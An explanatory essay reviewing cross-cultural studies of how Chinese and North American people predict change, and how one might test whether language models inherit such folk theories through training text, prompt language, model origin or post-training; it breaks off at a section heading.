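# Do language models inherit culturally specific folk theories of how situations change?

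## What a folk theory of change is, and how a language model could have one

A folk theory of change, which many psychologists call a "lay theory of change", is an everyday, usually unstated belief about how situations develop over time. Some people expect things to stay as they are or continue in the same direction, while others expect them to change or reverse. Since 2001, psychologists have found that Chinese and North American participants differ on average in these expectations. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and DeepSeek, learn from text that people wrote. When a user asks one whether a friendship will survive a quarrel or whether rents will keep rising, the answer often favors either continuity or change, and that tendency could come from folk theories reflected in the text.

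An old Chinese story illustrates one such belief. A farmer's horse runs away, and when his neighbours come to comfort him, he asks how they know it isn't a good thing. The horse comes back with a wild horse. The neighbours congratulate him, and he asks how they know it isn't a bad thing. His son tries to ride the new horse, falls and breaks a leg. Then war begins and the army takes the region's young men, but the son stays home because of his broken leg.

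The earliest known version of the story is in the *Huainanzi*, a philosophical collection from the second century BCE. Ji, Nisbett and Su opened *Culture, Change, and Prediction* (2001), their report of the first experiments on the subject, with this story. They took its lesson to be that an extreme state of events suggests its opposite is about to occur. This is a reversal expectation, the expectation that a state or trend will turn towards its opposite. Some writers call it cyclical or dialectical. The neighbours have a linear expectation, that a state will last or a trend will continue in the same direction, so they expect the lost horse to remain a loss.

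The farmer never predicts anything, though; he asks how anyone could know. The story can therefore also be read as advice to withhold judgement rather than to expect a change. The difference matters when a psychologist asks how likely the luck is to turn, because someone with no idea might say 50 per cent, while someone who expects it to turn should give a higher number.

### Three questions about change

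"Do you expect change?" combines at least three questions: whether a present state will change at all, whether a trend will keep its direction, and whether its speed will change. Ji and colleagues had a separate hypothesis for each. One graph from their experiments illustrates the need to separate them. It showed the world economy's growth rate falling by 0.4 points and then by 0.8, from 3.2% in 1995 to 2.8% in 1997 and 2.0% in 1999.

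Suppose someone forecasts 1.8% growth for 2001. This person expects no change of state, because the economy is still growing, and no change of direction, because growth is still slowing. They do expect a change of speed, because the growth rate falls by only 0.2 points, a smaller drop than before. A forecast of 2.5% would have been a reversal of direction.

The definition of a linear expectation is also ambiguous. *Cultural Asymmetry Between Perceptions of Past and Future Personal Change* (2019), a study of British and Chinese students, describes people with a linear theory as expecting things either to be stable or to continue along past trends. These two expectations can lead to opposite forecasts. For example, a firm that has lost money for five years, but less each year, will lose money again if its current state lasts, but will soon make a profit if the trend continues. Both forecasts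 are linear, even though only the second is a forecast of change.

This matters for the most common kind of test, the expectation-of-change task, which describes a present state and asks how likely a different future state is. A high estimate shows that the respondent expects the state to change. It can also show that the respondent expects a reversal, but only if the scenario already included a trend.

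### The wider family of beliefs, and some that lie outside it

Peng and Nisbett's *Culture, Dialectics, and Reasoning About Contradiction* (1999) treats expectations about change as part of a broader folk wisdom in which the world is in flux, opposites coexist and everything is connected. This is called naive dialecticism, where "naive" means untaught rather than foolish. In the dialectic of Marx and Engels, a thesis and its antithesis give way to a synthesis, whereas a naive dialectical thinker may accept the contradiction without resolving it.

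Expecting reversals fits with the belief in flux, but it is only one part of naive dialecticism and doesn't follow from the other parts. For example, a person can accept that they both love their partner and find them maddening, yet have no view about whether the relationship will last.

The contrast between holistic and analytic thinking is broader still. Holistic thinkers attend to context and relations, while analytic thinkers attend to single objects, categories and rules. *Culture and Systems of Thought* (Nisbett, Peng and colleagues, 2001) illustrates this with an experiment in which Japanese and American participants described an animated underwater scene. The Americans usually started with the most prominent fish, the Japanese with the setting, such as the lake or pond. In Ji and colleagues' account, people who attend to few causes build simple models, which tend to project the present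 course forward, while people who attend to many causes can see more reasons why that course might change. The link is plausible, but a person could weigh many factors and still conclude that nothing will happen.

These are all claims about averages, and the group labels need care. Nisbett and colleagues acknowledge that most participants in this research were students, and that most of the people of European culture were Americans, who may differ more from East Asians than Europeans or Latin Americans do. A 2026 meta-analysis by Julie Spencer-Rodgers and colleagues, which pooled 139 studies from 28 countries, also suggests that "the West" should not be treated as one group. According to UC Santa Barbara's *Culture plays key role in people comfortable with contradiction and change*, South Korea, Japan and China had the highest average levels of dialectical thinking, many English-speaking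 countries came near the middle of the scale, and several Latin American countries came lower. This ordering is approximate, because many countries contributed only one or a few studies, mostly of urban university students, according to PsyPost's *East Asian countries lead the world in embracing contradiction and change*. Spencer-Rodgers adds that not everyone in East Asia thinks dialectically and that many people in Western cultures do. Ji's research page at Queen's University uses "relatively speaking" to qualify the claim that European North Americans hold a linear theory of change and Chinese a cyclical one.

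A folk theory of change is also different from a value, though the two are easy to confuse. A folk theory concerns what will happen, while a value concerns what matters to a person. A civil servant can value stability above everything else and still expect upheaval by spring. Psychologists measure values by asking people what matters to them. In *Cultural Asymmetry*, for example, students rated how important power, achievement and eight other things were to them.

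Expecting reversals is also different from being optimistic. People who expect reversals are hopeful in bad times and gloomy in good ones, while people who expect trends to continue are the opposite. Ji and colleagues found no difference in optimism between their Chinese and American students, even where the two groups chose differently shaped curves for their lifetime happiness. *Cultural Differences in People's Psychological Response to COVID-19*, on Chinese and Euro-Canadian participants, suggests that naive dialecticism may be among the causes of group differences in optimism, which also treats the two as distinct, though the study did not measure the link.

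The belief that people can improve their traits and abilities, popularly called "growth mindset", looks closer, but thinking that something could change with effort is different from expecting that it will change, probably into its opposite. Psychologists call the growth mindset belief an incremental theory, and the belief that traits are fixed an entity theory. Lee, Permyakova and Sheveleva (2020), in *Reducing Negative Attitudes Toward Immigrants in Russia and Taiwan*, gave about 200 students in each place a questionnaire on both incremental beliefs and naive dialecticism. The Taiwanese students scored higher on naive dialecticism, 4.48 against 4.06 on a six-point scale, but the groups did not differ on the incremental scale. The two scores were not significantly correlated among the men or the women of either sample. This evidence is a little indirect, since the incremental items were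 about whether the world can change, not whether personal traits can, and the dialecticism items were about the self.

### The philosophers behind the theory

Psychologists tend to trace these expectations back more than two thousand years. On the Chinese side, they start with the Book of Changes, a divination text with layers of philosophical commentary. It consists of 64 hexagrams, figures made of six stacked lines, each either broken (yin, the passive force) or unbroken (yang, the active one). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Philosophy of Change (Yijing)* explains that the lines of the first hexagram, from the bottom up, follow a dragon that is hidden, then emerges, wavers, flies, and finally turns arrogant and falls. An early commentary treats this as a cycle in which the dragon must go back into hiding and start again. The order of the whole book follows a similar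 pattern, with the perfectly arranged hexagram, "Ferrying Complete", second to last and "Ferrying Incomplete" last.

The other Chinese source is the *Laozi*, or *Daodejing*, the classic of Daoism. In James Legge's translation at the Internet Classics Archive, the Way moves "by contraries" in chapter 40 (the Chinese word, *fan*, can also mean return), and in chapter 58 happiness is found beside misery and misery beneath happiness. This is a clear expectation of reversal. However, the next line is the same question the farmer asks, "Who knows what either will come to in the end?" According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the book's central concepts are open to interpretation, and this passage supports both a forecast of reversal and doubt about how things will end.

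Ji and colleagues cite Parmenides, who wrote in the early fifth century BCE, for the Greek view. He argued that what exists cannot come into being, because it would have to come from what does not exist, which nobody can even think of. He concluded by similar reasoning that it cannot perish or move. This is awkward support for linear expectations, because ruling out all change is different from saying that trends continue. For that part of the idea, Ji and colleagues rely on a 1964 article in *Psychoanalytic Review*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Parmenides* (2008) reports that scholars disagree about whether he thought the changing world was an illusion, and most of his poem, now largely lost, explained how the heavens, the earth and living things came about.

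Heraclitus, active in Ephesus around 500 BCE, is a clear counterexample. He held that living and dead, waking and sleeping, and young and old each change into the other and back again, a view that would fit in the Book of Changes. Ji and colleagues mention him, citing the remark that nobody can step into the same river twice, but reply that most Greeks did not stress cyclical change. The remark is probably not his. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Heraclitus* argues that the only genuine river fragment describes different waters flowing over people who step into the same rivers. On its reading, he meant that some things stay the same only by changing, as a river remains a river only while its water flows.

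So the ancient texts illustrate the two expectations well, but they are poor evidence about who holds which today. They matter more directly for a language model, because its training data includes old books and their translations. English-language text includes the farmer story and the *Laozi*, and Chinese-language text includes plenty of market reports that extrapolate rising trends.

### How a language model comes to answer

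A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. It takes in text as a series of tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones, and gives a probability for every token that could come next. During training, software runs through trillions of tokens of books, web pages and other writing. At each step it takes the probability *p* that the model gave to the actual next token, computes a penalty of −log *p*, and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce that penalty. Much of the writing describes how situations develop, so a model that has to predict what follows "After three years of losses, the company finally" must learn something about how people's accounts of such things usually go, even though nobody enters a rule about it.

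The resulting model can continue a text but is not yet much use as an assistant, so developers give it further training, called post-training. They train it on example conversations, have people or other models compare its answers, and adjust it to make the preferred kind more probable. They also reward correct solutions to problems that software can check. Any of this could change what the model writes about the future. For instance, if raters like encouraging replies, the model may become more likely to tell someone out of work that their situation will improve.

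The prompt is the text a user gives the model, and the prompt language is the human language of that text. A tester can record the model's default tendency, which is how it answers when the prompt doesn't specify whose view to take. The tester can also use cultural prompting, which means telling the model to answer as a person from a named country or culture. Model origin, the country of the company that built the model, is separate from both. These distinctions are useful for pluralistic alignment, the effort to design AI systems that serve people with different values and outlooks, because a model might take on an outlook on request and still have a different one by default.

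The software generates an answer by repeatedly drawing a token according to the model's probabilities and adding it to the text. A setting called temperature, *T*, controls how random the draw is. It raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results so that they sum to one. If a model gives "improve" a probability of 60% and "worsen" 40%, it writes "improve" 60% of the time at a temperature of 1. That share rises to 69% at 0.5 and falls to 55% at 2. At zero, the software by convention always takes the most likely token, so the share is 100%. A slight difference in probability can therefore look like certainty if the tester sets the temperature to zero, and asking the same question a hundred times at that setting adds almost no information.

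A tendency of this sort need not be a belief. A model given the words "what goes up" will very likely continue with "must come down", because that is how the saying goes. This completion describes a reversal, but it isn't enough to infer that the model expects house prices to fall. A person who believes that prices will fall puts off buying, argues with friends who disagree, and is surprised when prices rise. A model's answers may or may not be consistent across situations in this way, and a regular pattern on one kind of question doesn't show whether they are.

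Inconsistent answers alone don't show that a model lacks a folk theory of change. If a model expects reversals in Chinese and continuations in English, that might suggest there is no single view behind its answers, but people's thinking can shift with language too. Ji's page at Queen's University describes bilingual participants from mainland China and Taiwan who grouped objects more by their relationships when tested in Chinese than when tested in English. Philosophers dispute whether any model has beliefs, but researchers can test for a folk theory without resolving that dispute, by checking whether a tendency holds up across many scenarios and rewordings. Whether the tendency comes from the training text, post-training or the prompt itself is a further question.

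## What Chinese and North American participants predict

The first experiments, the five studies in Ji and colleagues' 2001 paper, compared students at the University of Michigan and Beijing University. The American participants came from Michigan's psychology subject pool and earned course credit, while the Chinese participants came from various departments and were paid.

In the first study, 56 American and 63 Chinese students read four short scenarios and gave a probability from 0 to 100% for what might happen next. The characters had Chinese names in the Chinese version.

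| How likely is it that... | Chinese mean | American mean |
|---|---|---|
| a couple who have dated for two years will break up after graduation? | 60% | 40% |
| two children who are fighting at kindergarten will become lovers some day? | 66% | 53% |
| a man from a poor family who managed to go to college will become rich? | 43% | 22% |
| a high-school chess champion of three years will lose his next game, against his strongest opponent? | 53% | 29% |

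Across the four questions, Chinese participants gave an average estimate of 56% and Americans 36%. The published test statistic (F = 75.34) implies a gap of about 1.6 standard deviations, which is very large for social psychology. The groups still overlap. If the answers in each group follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen Beijing student would give higher estimates than a randomly chosen Michigan student about 87% of the time.

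Some of these answers are odd as probabilities. Very few children who fight at kindergarten become lovers, yet both groups put the chance above one half. Perhaps the students were judging whether such a thing could happen rather than how often it does. The scenarios also mix different kinds of change. A couple breaking up fits the idea of a reversal, but the man from the poor family has already begun to rise by getting to college, so becoming rich would continue his trend.

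### Would a habit of giving higher numbers explain it?

Ji and colleagues worded all four questions so that a high number meant change. A group that tends to give higher numbers whatever the question would therefore seem to expect more change, even if it had no particular view of how situations develop. Also asking each question in reverse would have helped detect this. A student who puts the chance of a break-up at 60% should put the chance that the couple stay together at about 40%. Answering 60% to both would reflect a habit with numbers rather than a view about couples.

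Ji raised a similar problem with someone else's work in a 2010 comment, which appears in a list of abstracts from Queen's University. Ji objected to comparing cultures on Likert-type scales, where people choose a number to show how far they agree, because such scales are known to produce spurious differences. Percentages aren't quite the same, but the worry applies to them too, and to one of Ji's own surveys. During the SARS outbreak, students in Beijing reported both more inconvenience from the disease and more positive changes than students in Toronto did. Ji and colleagues took this as a sign of a dialectical view of events. It may be, but the results would look the same if the Beijing students tended to give higher answers to every question.

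Another possible explanation is that Chinese participants tend to answer near the middle of the scale. Someone who thinks, like the farmer, that nobody can know what will happen might answer 50% every time. This would explain the chess and wealth questions, where the Chinese means are much closer to 50% than the American ones. It doesn't explain the kindergarten question, where the Chinese mean is further from 50%, or the break-up question, where both means are ten points from 50%.

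### Predictions from graphs

The second study in the 2001 paper avoids the simplest form of the problem. Ji and colleagues gave 48 American and 63 Chinese students 12 graphs, each with three points showing a trend in something like the worldwide death rate for cancer. The students assigned probabilities, totaling 100%, to the next point being higher than, lower than, or the same as the last one.

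Because the three estimates must total 100%, a student who likes high numbers can't inflate all of them. The graphs also included both rising and falling trends. A preference for answering "up" would look like an expectation of continuation on a rising graph and of reversal on a falling one, so it could not produce reversals on both.

On all 12 graphs, the Americans gave a higher probability than the Chinese that the trend would continue. The Chinese gave more weight to a reversal. The gap in expectations of continuation was about 1.0 standard deviation for trends that were slowing down and about 1.3 for trends that were speeding up. Ji and colleagues had predicted the larger gap for accelerating trends, reasoning that Chinese students would see a steeper movement as closer to its turning point, while Americans would see it as a sign of more to come. Both gaps are smaller than the 1.6 in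 the first study. This is consistent with a number habit having inflated the first result, but the two tasks are too different for the comparison to settle it.

The 100% rule still lets people spread their estimates evenly. Suppose a student thinks a trend has a 60% chance of continuing, a 30% chance of reversing and a 10% chance of levelling off. Adding 20 points to each gives 80, 50 and 30, which total 160. Scaled back to 100%, they become 50, 31 and 19. The student now looks less committed to continuation and slightly more inclined towards reversal, without having changed their mind about which is likelier.

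The third study avoids that problem by not asking for probabilities. Seventy-five American and 58 Chinese students saw the same graphs and drew the next two points. The Americans mostly extended the line between the last two points they had seen. The Chinese students departed from that line more, and the gap between the groups was larger at the second drawn point than at the first, clearly for three of the four types of curve and marginally for the fourth. For every type, a larger share of the Chinese students drew at least one reversal, which hedging alone does not obviously explain.

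The Chinese students also reported more confidence in their predictions in both graph studies. This may not be further evidence against hedging, because they rated their confidence on a numerical scale (from 1 to 8 in the second study), and a habit of giving high numbers would raise those ratings.

### Happiness over a lifetime, and who sounds wise

In the fourth study, 181 Chinese and 140 American students chose which of 18 curves best represented their happiness over their whole lives. Six curves were straight lines, and four of the 12 nonlinear ones reversed direction. Because participants chose a picture, their answers didn't depend on how they tend to use numbers.

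Chinese students more often chose curves that bent or reversed, and Americans more often chose straight lines, but the difference was much weaker than in the other studies (p ≈ 0.04). The clearest contrast was for one U-shaped curve, chosen by 22.1% of the Chinese students (about 40 of 181) and 12.1% of the Americans (about 17 of 140). Nearly four in five Chinese students chose something else.

In the fifth study, the students who had answered the questions about couples and chess read stories in which someone predicts a reversal, and ranked possible reasons for the remark by likelihood. In one story, Sharon wins $10,000 in a lottery and her classmate Mike says it could be a bad thing for her. In another, Joan has had a smooth life but loses her job, and Jack says it could be a good thing. Across the five stories, the Chinese students ranked "he was wise" higher than the Americans did, while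 the Americans ranked jealousy or envy higher. In the stories about misfortune, the Chinese students also thought it more likely that the speaker saw a chance for the person to mature.

The Chinese students also tended to rank dislike a little higher than the Americans did (p = .07), so they weren't just being charitable. Because ranking makes everyone use the same numbers, the study also avoids the problem of the two groups using numbers differently. But it measures what students think of a remark, not what they themselves expect to happen. A student could admire Jack's remark because it sounds like the farmer in the story and still expect Joan to be out of work for a long time.

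### When the difference appears in childhood

If the difference comes from a culture's folk theory, children should have to learn it. Ji tested this in *The Leopard Cannot Change His Spots, or Can He* (2008) by asking Chinese and Canadian children aged 7, 9 and 11 to make predictions about performance, relationships, happiness and parents' incomes. According to the abstract in the Queen's University list, Chinese children predicted no more change than Canadian children at age 7, slightly more at 9 and significantly more at 11. According to Ji's own Queen's University page, however, the first significant differences appeared at age 9.

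Votruba and Kwan (2018), in *When in Rome Think Like a Roman*, a review chapter on how such thinking shifts, take the age pattern as evidence that people acquire these expectations through socialization. That seems right but incomplete. Children also learn at school how to use percentages and rating scales, so a difference in answers that grows with age doesn't by itself show that they have learned a folk theory.

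The pattern was the same whether a story began with an extremely good or bad state or with a neutral one. A neutral state has no opposite, so in those stories the older Chinese children were expecting more change rather than more reversals. This fits the broad belief that the world is in flux better than the narrower idea that extremes produce their opposites.

### Shares, coins and basketball

People decide whether to buy or sell shares partly by how they expect prices to change. *To buy or to sell* (Ji, Zhang and Guo, 2008) reports four studies comparing Canadian and Chinese decisions about shares. The Canadians were more willing than the Chinese to sell and less willing to buy when a price was falling, and the reverse when it was rising. A tendency in one group to give higher numbers can't explain this, because that group would then have been more willing to buy in both cases.

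The groups also differed when a price's early trend was different from its recent one. The Canadians tended to expect the latest movement to continue and ignored earlier movements when deciding whether to sell. The Chinese predicted that the dominant trend would reverse, and considered both early and recent movements. Votruba and Kwan report that, when asked for their reasons, Western participants tended to argue that the price would continue its trend, while East Asian participants more often argued that it would reverse. Ji, Zhang and Guo's final study found the difference again among experienced individual investors, and is one of the few studies here that don't rely on students.

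A later study by other researchers suggests a weaker link between forecasts and actions. In *Trend following or reversal*, Rieger, Wang and colleagues (2022) surveyed 339 participants in Switzerland, Ukraine and China. Consistent with the earlier work, the Swiss tended to extrapolate recent stock market movements and the Chinese tended to predict reversals. The Ukrainian students were optimistic whether the market had risen or fallen. Despite these different forecasts, all three groups held on to shares that had lost money and sold those that had gained. When buying, both the Swiss and the Chinese followed the trend.

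This need not contradict the 2008 result, since a group can follow trends and still follow them less than Canadians do. But the Chinese participants followed the trend when buying while forecasting that it would reverse. They may have thought a rise would last long enough to profit from, or felt safer with a share that had been doing well. In either case, we can't reliably infer what people will do with their money from what they forecast.

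Gambling gives a simpler test, because the outcome is either a success or a failure. In *Culture and gambling fallacies*, Ji, McGeorge and colleagues (2015) had students at a Canadian university guess the results of virtual coin tosses. The researchers told them the tosses were random, but had fixed the results so that everyone had runs of three or six right or wrong guesses. After each run, the students predicted whether their next guess would be right. Forty-one were Euro-Canadian and 40 were Asian, nearly all of them Chinese or Chinese Canadian.

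In the second experiment, 63 Euro-Canadian students and 100 students at a university in central China answered a questionnaire about a basketball player who had made or missed 5 or 15 shots in a row. They predicted the player's next shot.

| What had just happened | Euro-Canadians expecting success next | Asian or Chinese students expecting success next |
|---|---|---|
| 3 wrong coin guesses | 51% | 70% |
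| 6 wrong coin guesses | 32% | 53% |
| 3 right coin guesses | 63% | 50% |
| 6 right coin guesses | 71% | 60% |
| 5 missed shots | 17% | 25% |
| 15 missed shots | 8% | 21% |
| 5 successful shots | 86% | 74% |
| 15 successful shots | 89% | 85% |

Ji and colleagues describe the coin results as showing that the Asian students were more prone to the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a run of one outcome makes the opposite one due. The comparison between groups supports this, but the Asian students' own answers are less clear. Across both run lengths, 61% of their answers predicted a win after losses and 55% predicted a win after wins, which is not a statistically significant difference. Someone who believes in reversals should expect a loss after wins, but most of their answers predicted another win. The Euro-Canadians' answers depended much more on the preceding run, with 41% predicting a win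 after losses and 67% after wins. The study is therefore better evidence that the Euro-Canadians expected runs to continue than that the Asian students expected them to reverse.

In the basketball experiment, most people in both groups made the linear prediction that the streak would continue rather than reverse. Overall, 78% of the Chinese students' predictions and 87% of the Euro-Canadians' went with the streak, a difference that just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = .053).

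Chinese participants in this literature may often be predicting moderation rather than full reversal. Four studies by Spina, Ji and colleagues, also in the Queen's University list, looked at regression toward the mean, the tendency for an extreme result to be followed by a more ordinary one. Chinese participants were more likely than Canadians to predict it in sport, health and weather. Someone can predict that this year's champion will do less well next year without expecting the champion to become a bad player.

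### What else might separate the groups

The Chinese students in the 2001 studies had grown up while their country's economy grew several-fold. A student who has watched poor neighbours get rich has good reason to give a poor graduate a better chance than 22%. That estimate would reflect knowledge about China rather than a general theory of how things develop.

This explanation is strongest for the question about wealth and weaker for the graphs, which showed both groups worldwide figures, such as the growth of the global economy. Also, living through twenty years of growth could just as well teach people to expect trends to continue as to expect them to reverse.

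*The Dialectical Self Around the World* (2026), a meta-analysis by Spencer-Rodgers and colleagues, gives some indirect evidence on this. The evidence is indirect because the meta-analysis pools results from a questionnaire about whether people see themselves as contradictory and changeable, not about what they expect to happen. PsyPost reports that countries' dialecticism scores had only weak relationships with economic development, globalization and education, and showed little sign of shifting over two decades. Scores were higher in countries with stronger Buddhist traditions and a history of rice farming. According to UC Santa Barbara, people of Asian descent in countries such as the United States and Canada also tended to score higher than other ethnic groups there, although they had not all lived through China's boom.

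Reasoning about change also varies a lot within each country. Votruba and Kwan describe research in which working-class Americans reasoned about change less linearly than other Americans, and older people were more inclined to look for compromise and consider several perspectives. *Culture Within* (Varnum, 2011), a University of Michigan dissertation, compared Russians and Americans on several habits of thought, including reasoning about change. Russians were more holistic than Americans, and people from working-class backgrounds were more holistic than people from middle-class ones. So less linear reasoning isn't unique to East Asia, and a sample of American university students probably makes Americans look more linear than they are.

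Student samples could distort the Chinese side in the opposite direction. Among Korean students, those in Oriental medicine held more holistic beliefs than those in other medical fields, and Votruba and Kwan suggest that a Western-influenced education encourages linear thinking. If so, Beijing students may expect fewer reversals than other Chinese people do. That would make the gap between the countries look smaller, while the other error makes it look larger, and nobody knows which effect is bigger. The Korean result also raises a concern about the 2001 paper, which compared students taking psychology in Michigan with students from many departments in Beijing. The groups also answered in different languages, and language alone can shift how some bilingual people reason.

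Alter and Kwan (2009), in *Cultural sharing in a global village*, found that European Americans predicted more change after exposure to East Asian places or symbols. Votruba and Kwan describe how European Americans in New York's Chinatown predicted more change in the weather than those on the Upper East Side. Those leaving an Asian supermarket put less of an imaginary $1,000 into shares that had been rising than those entering. In other experiments, a yin-yang symbol on a clipboard, a letterhead or the experimenter's T-shirt had the same effect, including among Wall Street professionals.

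If these effects are real, the same person can draw on both expectations, and culture affects which one comes to mind more easily. This would also count against the idea that the group difference only reflects how fast people's countries have changed. However, many similar effects from that period disappeared when other laboratories repeated the experiments. In the weather experiment, people who saw the symbol were more likely to predict rain after sunny days, but not significantly more likely to predict sun after rainy ones. Votruba and Kwan suggest that the symbol may have made people more cautious, which is different from making them expect reversals.

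### Replications, and a failure nearby

Li-Jun Ji wrote or co-wrote most of the prediction studies so far, so results from other teams are especially important. The Swiss and Chinese forecasts in Rieger and colleagues and a pilot study in Alter and Kwan both show a difference in the same direction as the 2001 paper. In the pilot study, European Americans predicted change less often than East Asians did.

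In *Cultural Differences in Expectations of Change and Tolerance for Contradiction*, Spencer-Rodgers, Williams and Peng (2010) review a decade of work and conclude that a substantial body of research has replicated and extended the core finding that dialectical thinkers expect more change when they explain and predict events. They also see related effects in areas ranging from emotion to decision making. However, Peng helped found this line of research, and a review that covers so many areas can make each one look better supported than it is.

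The clearest failures concern contradiction. Peng and Nisbett (1999) argued that Chinese participants tend to look for a middle way between opposing claims, whereas Americans tend to decide that one side is right. In *Do Easterners and Westerners Treat Contradiction Differently?*, Mercier and colleagues (2015) revisited two of those experiments and added a new one. Their Chinese and French participants behaved similarly in all three. Van der Henst and co-authors, in *Dealing with contradiction in a communicative context*, had already found that Japanese and French participants shared a bias towards their own position when someone contradicted it, and argued that this bias comes from a universal defence against being misled.

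A defender of the 1999 paper could reply that the French are not Americans, and that "Western" was always too broad a label. That is fair about the samples, but it narrows the original claim. The 2010 review came out five years before Mercier and colleagues' results, so it can't be used to answer them.

These failures matter less for predictions about change, which none of these experiments tested. They do weaken the idea that both tendencies follow from a single East Asian outlook. If the difference over contradiction is unreliable, it can't serve as evidence for the difference over change, which has to be supported separately.

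Researchers also disagree about where the difference comes from. Yama and Zakaria (2019), in *Explanations for cultural differences in thinking*, examine how robust the evidence is and discuss two familiar explanations, one based on analytic and holistic thinking and the other on ancient philosophy. They propose a third, based on how people communicate. In a "high-context" culture, speakers leave much unsaid because listeners can fill it in from the situation, while in a "low-context" culture they spell things out. This idea appeals to Yama and Zakaria partly because it might explain differences between Chinese and Japanese people, which a general contrast between East and West cannot.

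### How firm a yardstick this gives for models

Chinese participants have given more weight to change or reversal than North American participants in several kinds of task, and a number habit could explain little of the difference in most of them. The Swiss sample extends the contrast to one European country. The direction of the difference is fairly secure for forecasts from graphs and prices, but its size is much less certain. It was very large in the four scenarios, moderate for lifetime happiness and barely detectable for basketball.

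The averages from the four scenarios would make especially poor targets for a model. A model that answered 50% to every question by default would look more Chinese than American, because it would be six points from the Chinese average and 14 from the American one. A model that tended to say yes would look even more Chinese. Reversed questions, such as whether the couple will stay together, would expose both problems, because the first model would still answer 50% and the second would still give a high number.

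Labeling a model "Western" because it usually expects trends to continue would be just as misleading. A model that went with the basketball streak 80% of the time would be a few points more linear than the average Chinese participant in that experiment and a few points less linear than the average Euro-Canadian. The human studies measured a gap between groups answering the same questions, so the corresponding test for models is also a comparison, for instance between one model's answers in Chinese and in English, or between models from Chinese and American companies.

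## What it would mean for a model to inherit a folk theory

A model inherits a folk theory of change if it tends by default to expect either continuity or change, and that tendency comes from its training text and appears across different tasks. A difference between a model's Chinese and English answers isn't enough to show this, nor is a difference between a Chinese company's model and an American one.

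All three conditions matter. A model that predicts reversals only when a tester tells it to answer as someone from Beijing doesn't have the tendency by default. If the tendency appears only after post-training, the model learned it from the developer's examples and ratings rather than from the text. A model that predicts couples will break up but extends every graph in a straight line may have learned something about couples rather than a general theory of change.

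### What can pass for inheritance

Ji and colleagues' 2001 paper published its scenarios along with the students' average answers, so both are probably in the training text of most large models. A model that puts the chance of the couple breaking up at 60% in Chinese and 40% in English may just be repeating those averages. A tester can check this by writing new scenarios with the same structure, such as one about two business partners who have just finished a project. If the gap between the two languages disappears, the model was probably repeating the published answers.

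Cultural prompting can also mislead a tester. *Metaphors We Compute By* (2026), a preliminary audit of the metaphors a model wrote when prompted with different cultures, found that the model often used an American framing when no culture was named. Naming a culture changed the output, but for some combinations of culture and concept the model repeated nearly the same metaphor each time. Similarly, a model prompted to answer from a Chinese perspective could give the stereotyped prediction that every fortune will reverse, while still predicting that trends will continue when no culture is named.

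Translation can also create a difference. Psychologists often check a translated question by having someone translate it back, but Ji, Zhang and Nisbett (2004), in *Is It Culture or Is It Language?*, point out that this doesn't guarantee the two versions are equivalent. In their example, "pride" can become *jiao'ao*, usually a negative word in Chinese, or *zihao*, a positive one, and both translate back as "pride". If a scenario about a proud champion used *jiao'ao*, a model might predict a defeat because the word hints at arrogance, regardless of how it generally predicts change. Testers can reduce this problem by using several independent translations and writing some scenarios in Chinese first.

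### Four routes, and an experiment to separate them

Even a genuine tendency could have at least four causes. One way to separate them is to ask models from two countries the same questions in two languages. In *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms*, Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026) used this design with models from the American company OpenAI and the Chinese company Baidu, running each task 100 times for each combination of model and language. They tested thinking styles and emotional preferences rather than expectations of change. Neither language nor model origin consistently reproduced the cultural differences found in people.

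The first possible source is the overall mix of training text. A model uses the same adjustable numbers for every language, so what it learns from English can affect its answers in Chinese. Llama 2, a family of models that Meta released in 2023, learned from text that was 89.7% English and 0.13% Chinese (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024, *Do Llamas Work in English?*). If English text favors linear expectations, such a model might have them in Chinese too. *Do LLMs Capture Embodied Cognition and Cultural Variation?* (Wang, Chersoni and Huang, 2026) reports a similar effect with the words for "this" and "that". English and Chinese speakers interpret these words differently, but five models showed no such difference and defaulted to English-centered reasoning. If the training mix is the source, models from two companies that train on similar mixes should give about the same answers in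 both languages.

The tendency could instead depend on the language of the prompt. A Chinese prompt makes continuations typical of Chinese writing more probable, and Chinese writing may describe reversals more often. Both companies' models would then predict more change when prompted in Chinese.

A third possibility is that the developers' choices matter, including which text they collect and filter, who writes the example conversations, and which national rules they follow. If so, the gap between the two models should be the same in either language. The gap would count as inheritance only if the choice of training text produced it.

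Post-training could also add a tendency or remove one. If raters everywhere prefer cautious, balanced forecasts, models that used to differ will give similar answers. Hu and colleagues argue that post-training made their models all answer questions about emotion like a uniformly positive "helpful assistant".

The invented numbers below show the average probability that each model gives to change, on new scenarios with half of the questions reversed.

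| Source of the tendency | American model, English | American model, Chinese | Chinese model, English | Chinese model, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall mix of text | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Text in the prompt language | 35% | 50% | 35% | 50% |
| Choices tied to model origin | 35% | 35% | 50% | 50% |
| Post-training that makes answers uniform | 45% | 45% | 45% | 45% |
| Prompt language and model origin together | 35% | 40% | 40% | 55% |

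The language effect is the average of the two Chinese-prompt columns minus the average of the two English-prompt columns. It is 15 points when only the prompt language matters and zero when only model origin does. In the last row it is 10 points, the average of a 5-point shift between languages for the American model and a 15-point shift for the Chinese model. This difference between the two models' shifts is called an interaction. It could occur if the Chinese company trained its model on much more Chinese text, which gave the model more material for its answers in Chinese.

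The overall mix and uniform post-training both predict four equal numbers. To tell these explanations apart, a tester needs versions of the same models from before post-training. If their answers already matched, the mix is the more likely explanation. A gap that disappears during post-training suggests that post-training removed it. Other combinations are harder to interpret. Two companies with very different text mixes would produce what looks like an effect of model origin. Post-training mostly in English could change the English answers more than the Chinese ones, which would look like an effect of prompt language.

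Testing only two models is a further problem. Asking both models the same question 100 times gives a precise average for each, but little evidence about other models from the same countries. The two could also differ in size, age or other ways unrelated to nationality. A convincing test of the effect of model origin would need models from several companies in each country.

The most direct evidence of inheritance would come from training otherwise identical models on different text and comparing their forecasts. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs* (2025) used this approach for a different question, training models on different mixes of languages to see how they represented each language internally.

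### Do languages share one set of concepts?

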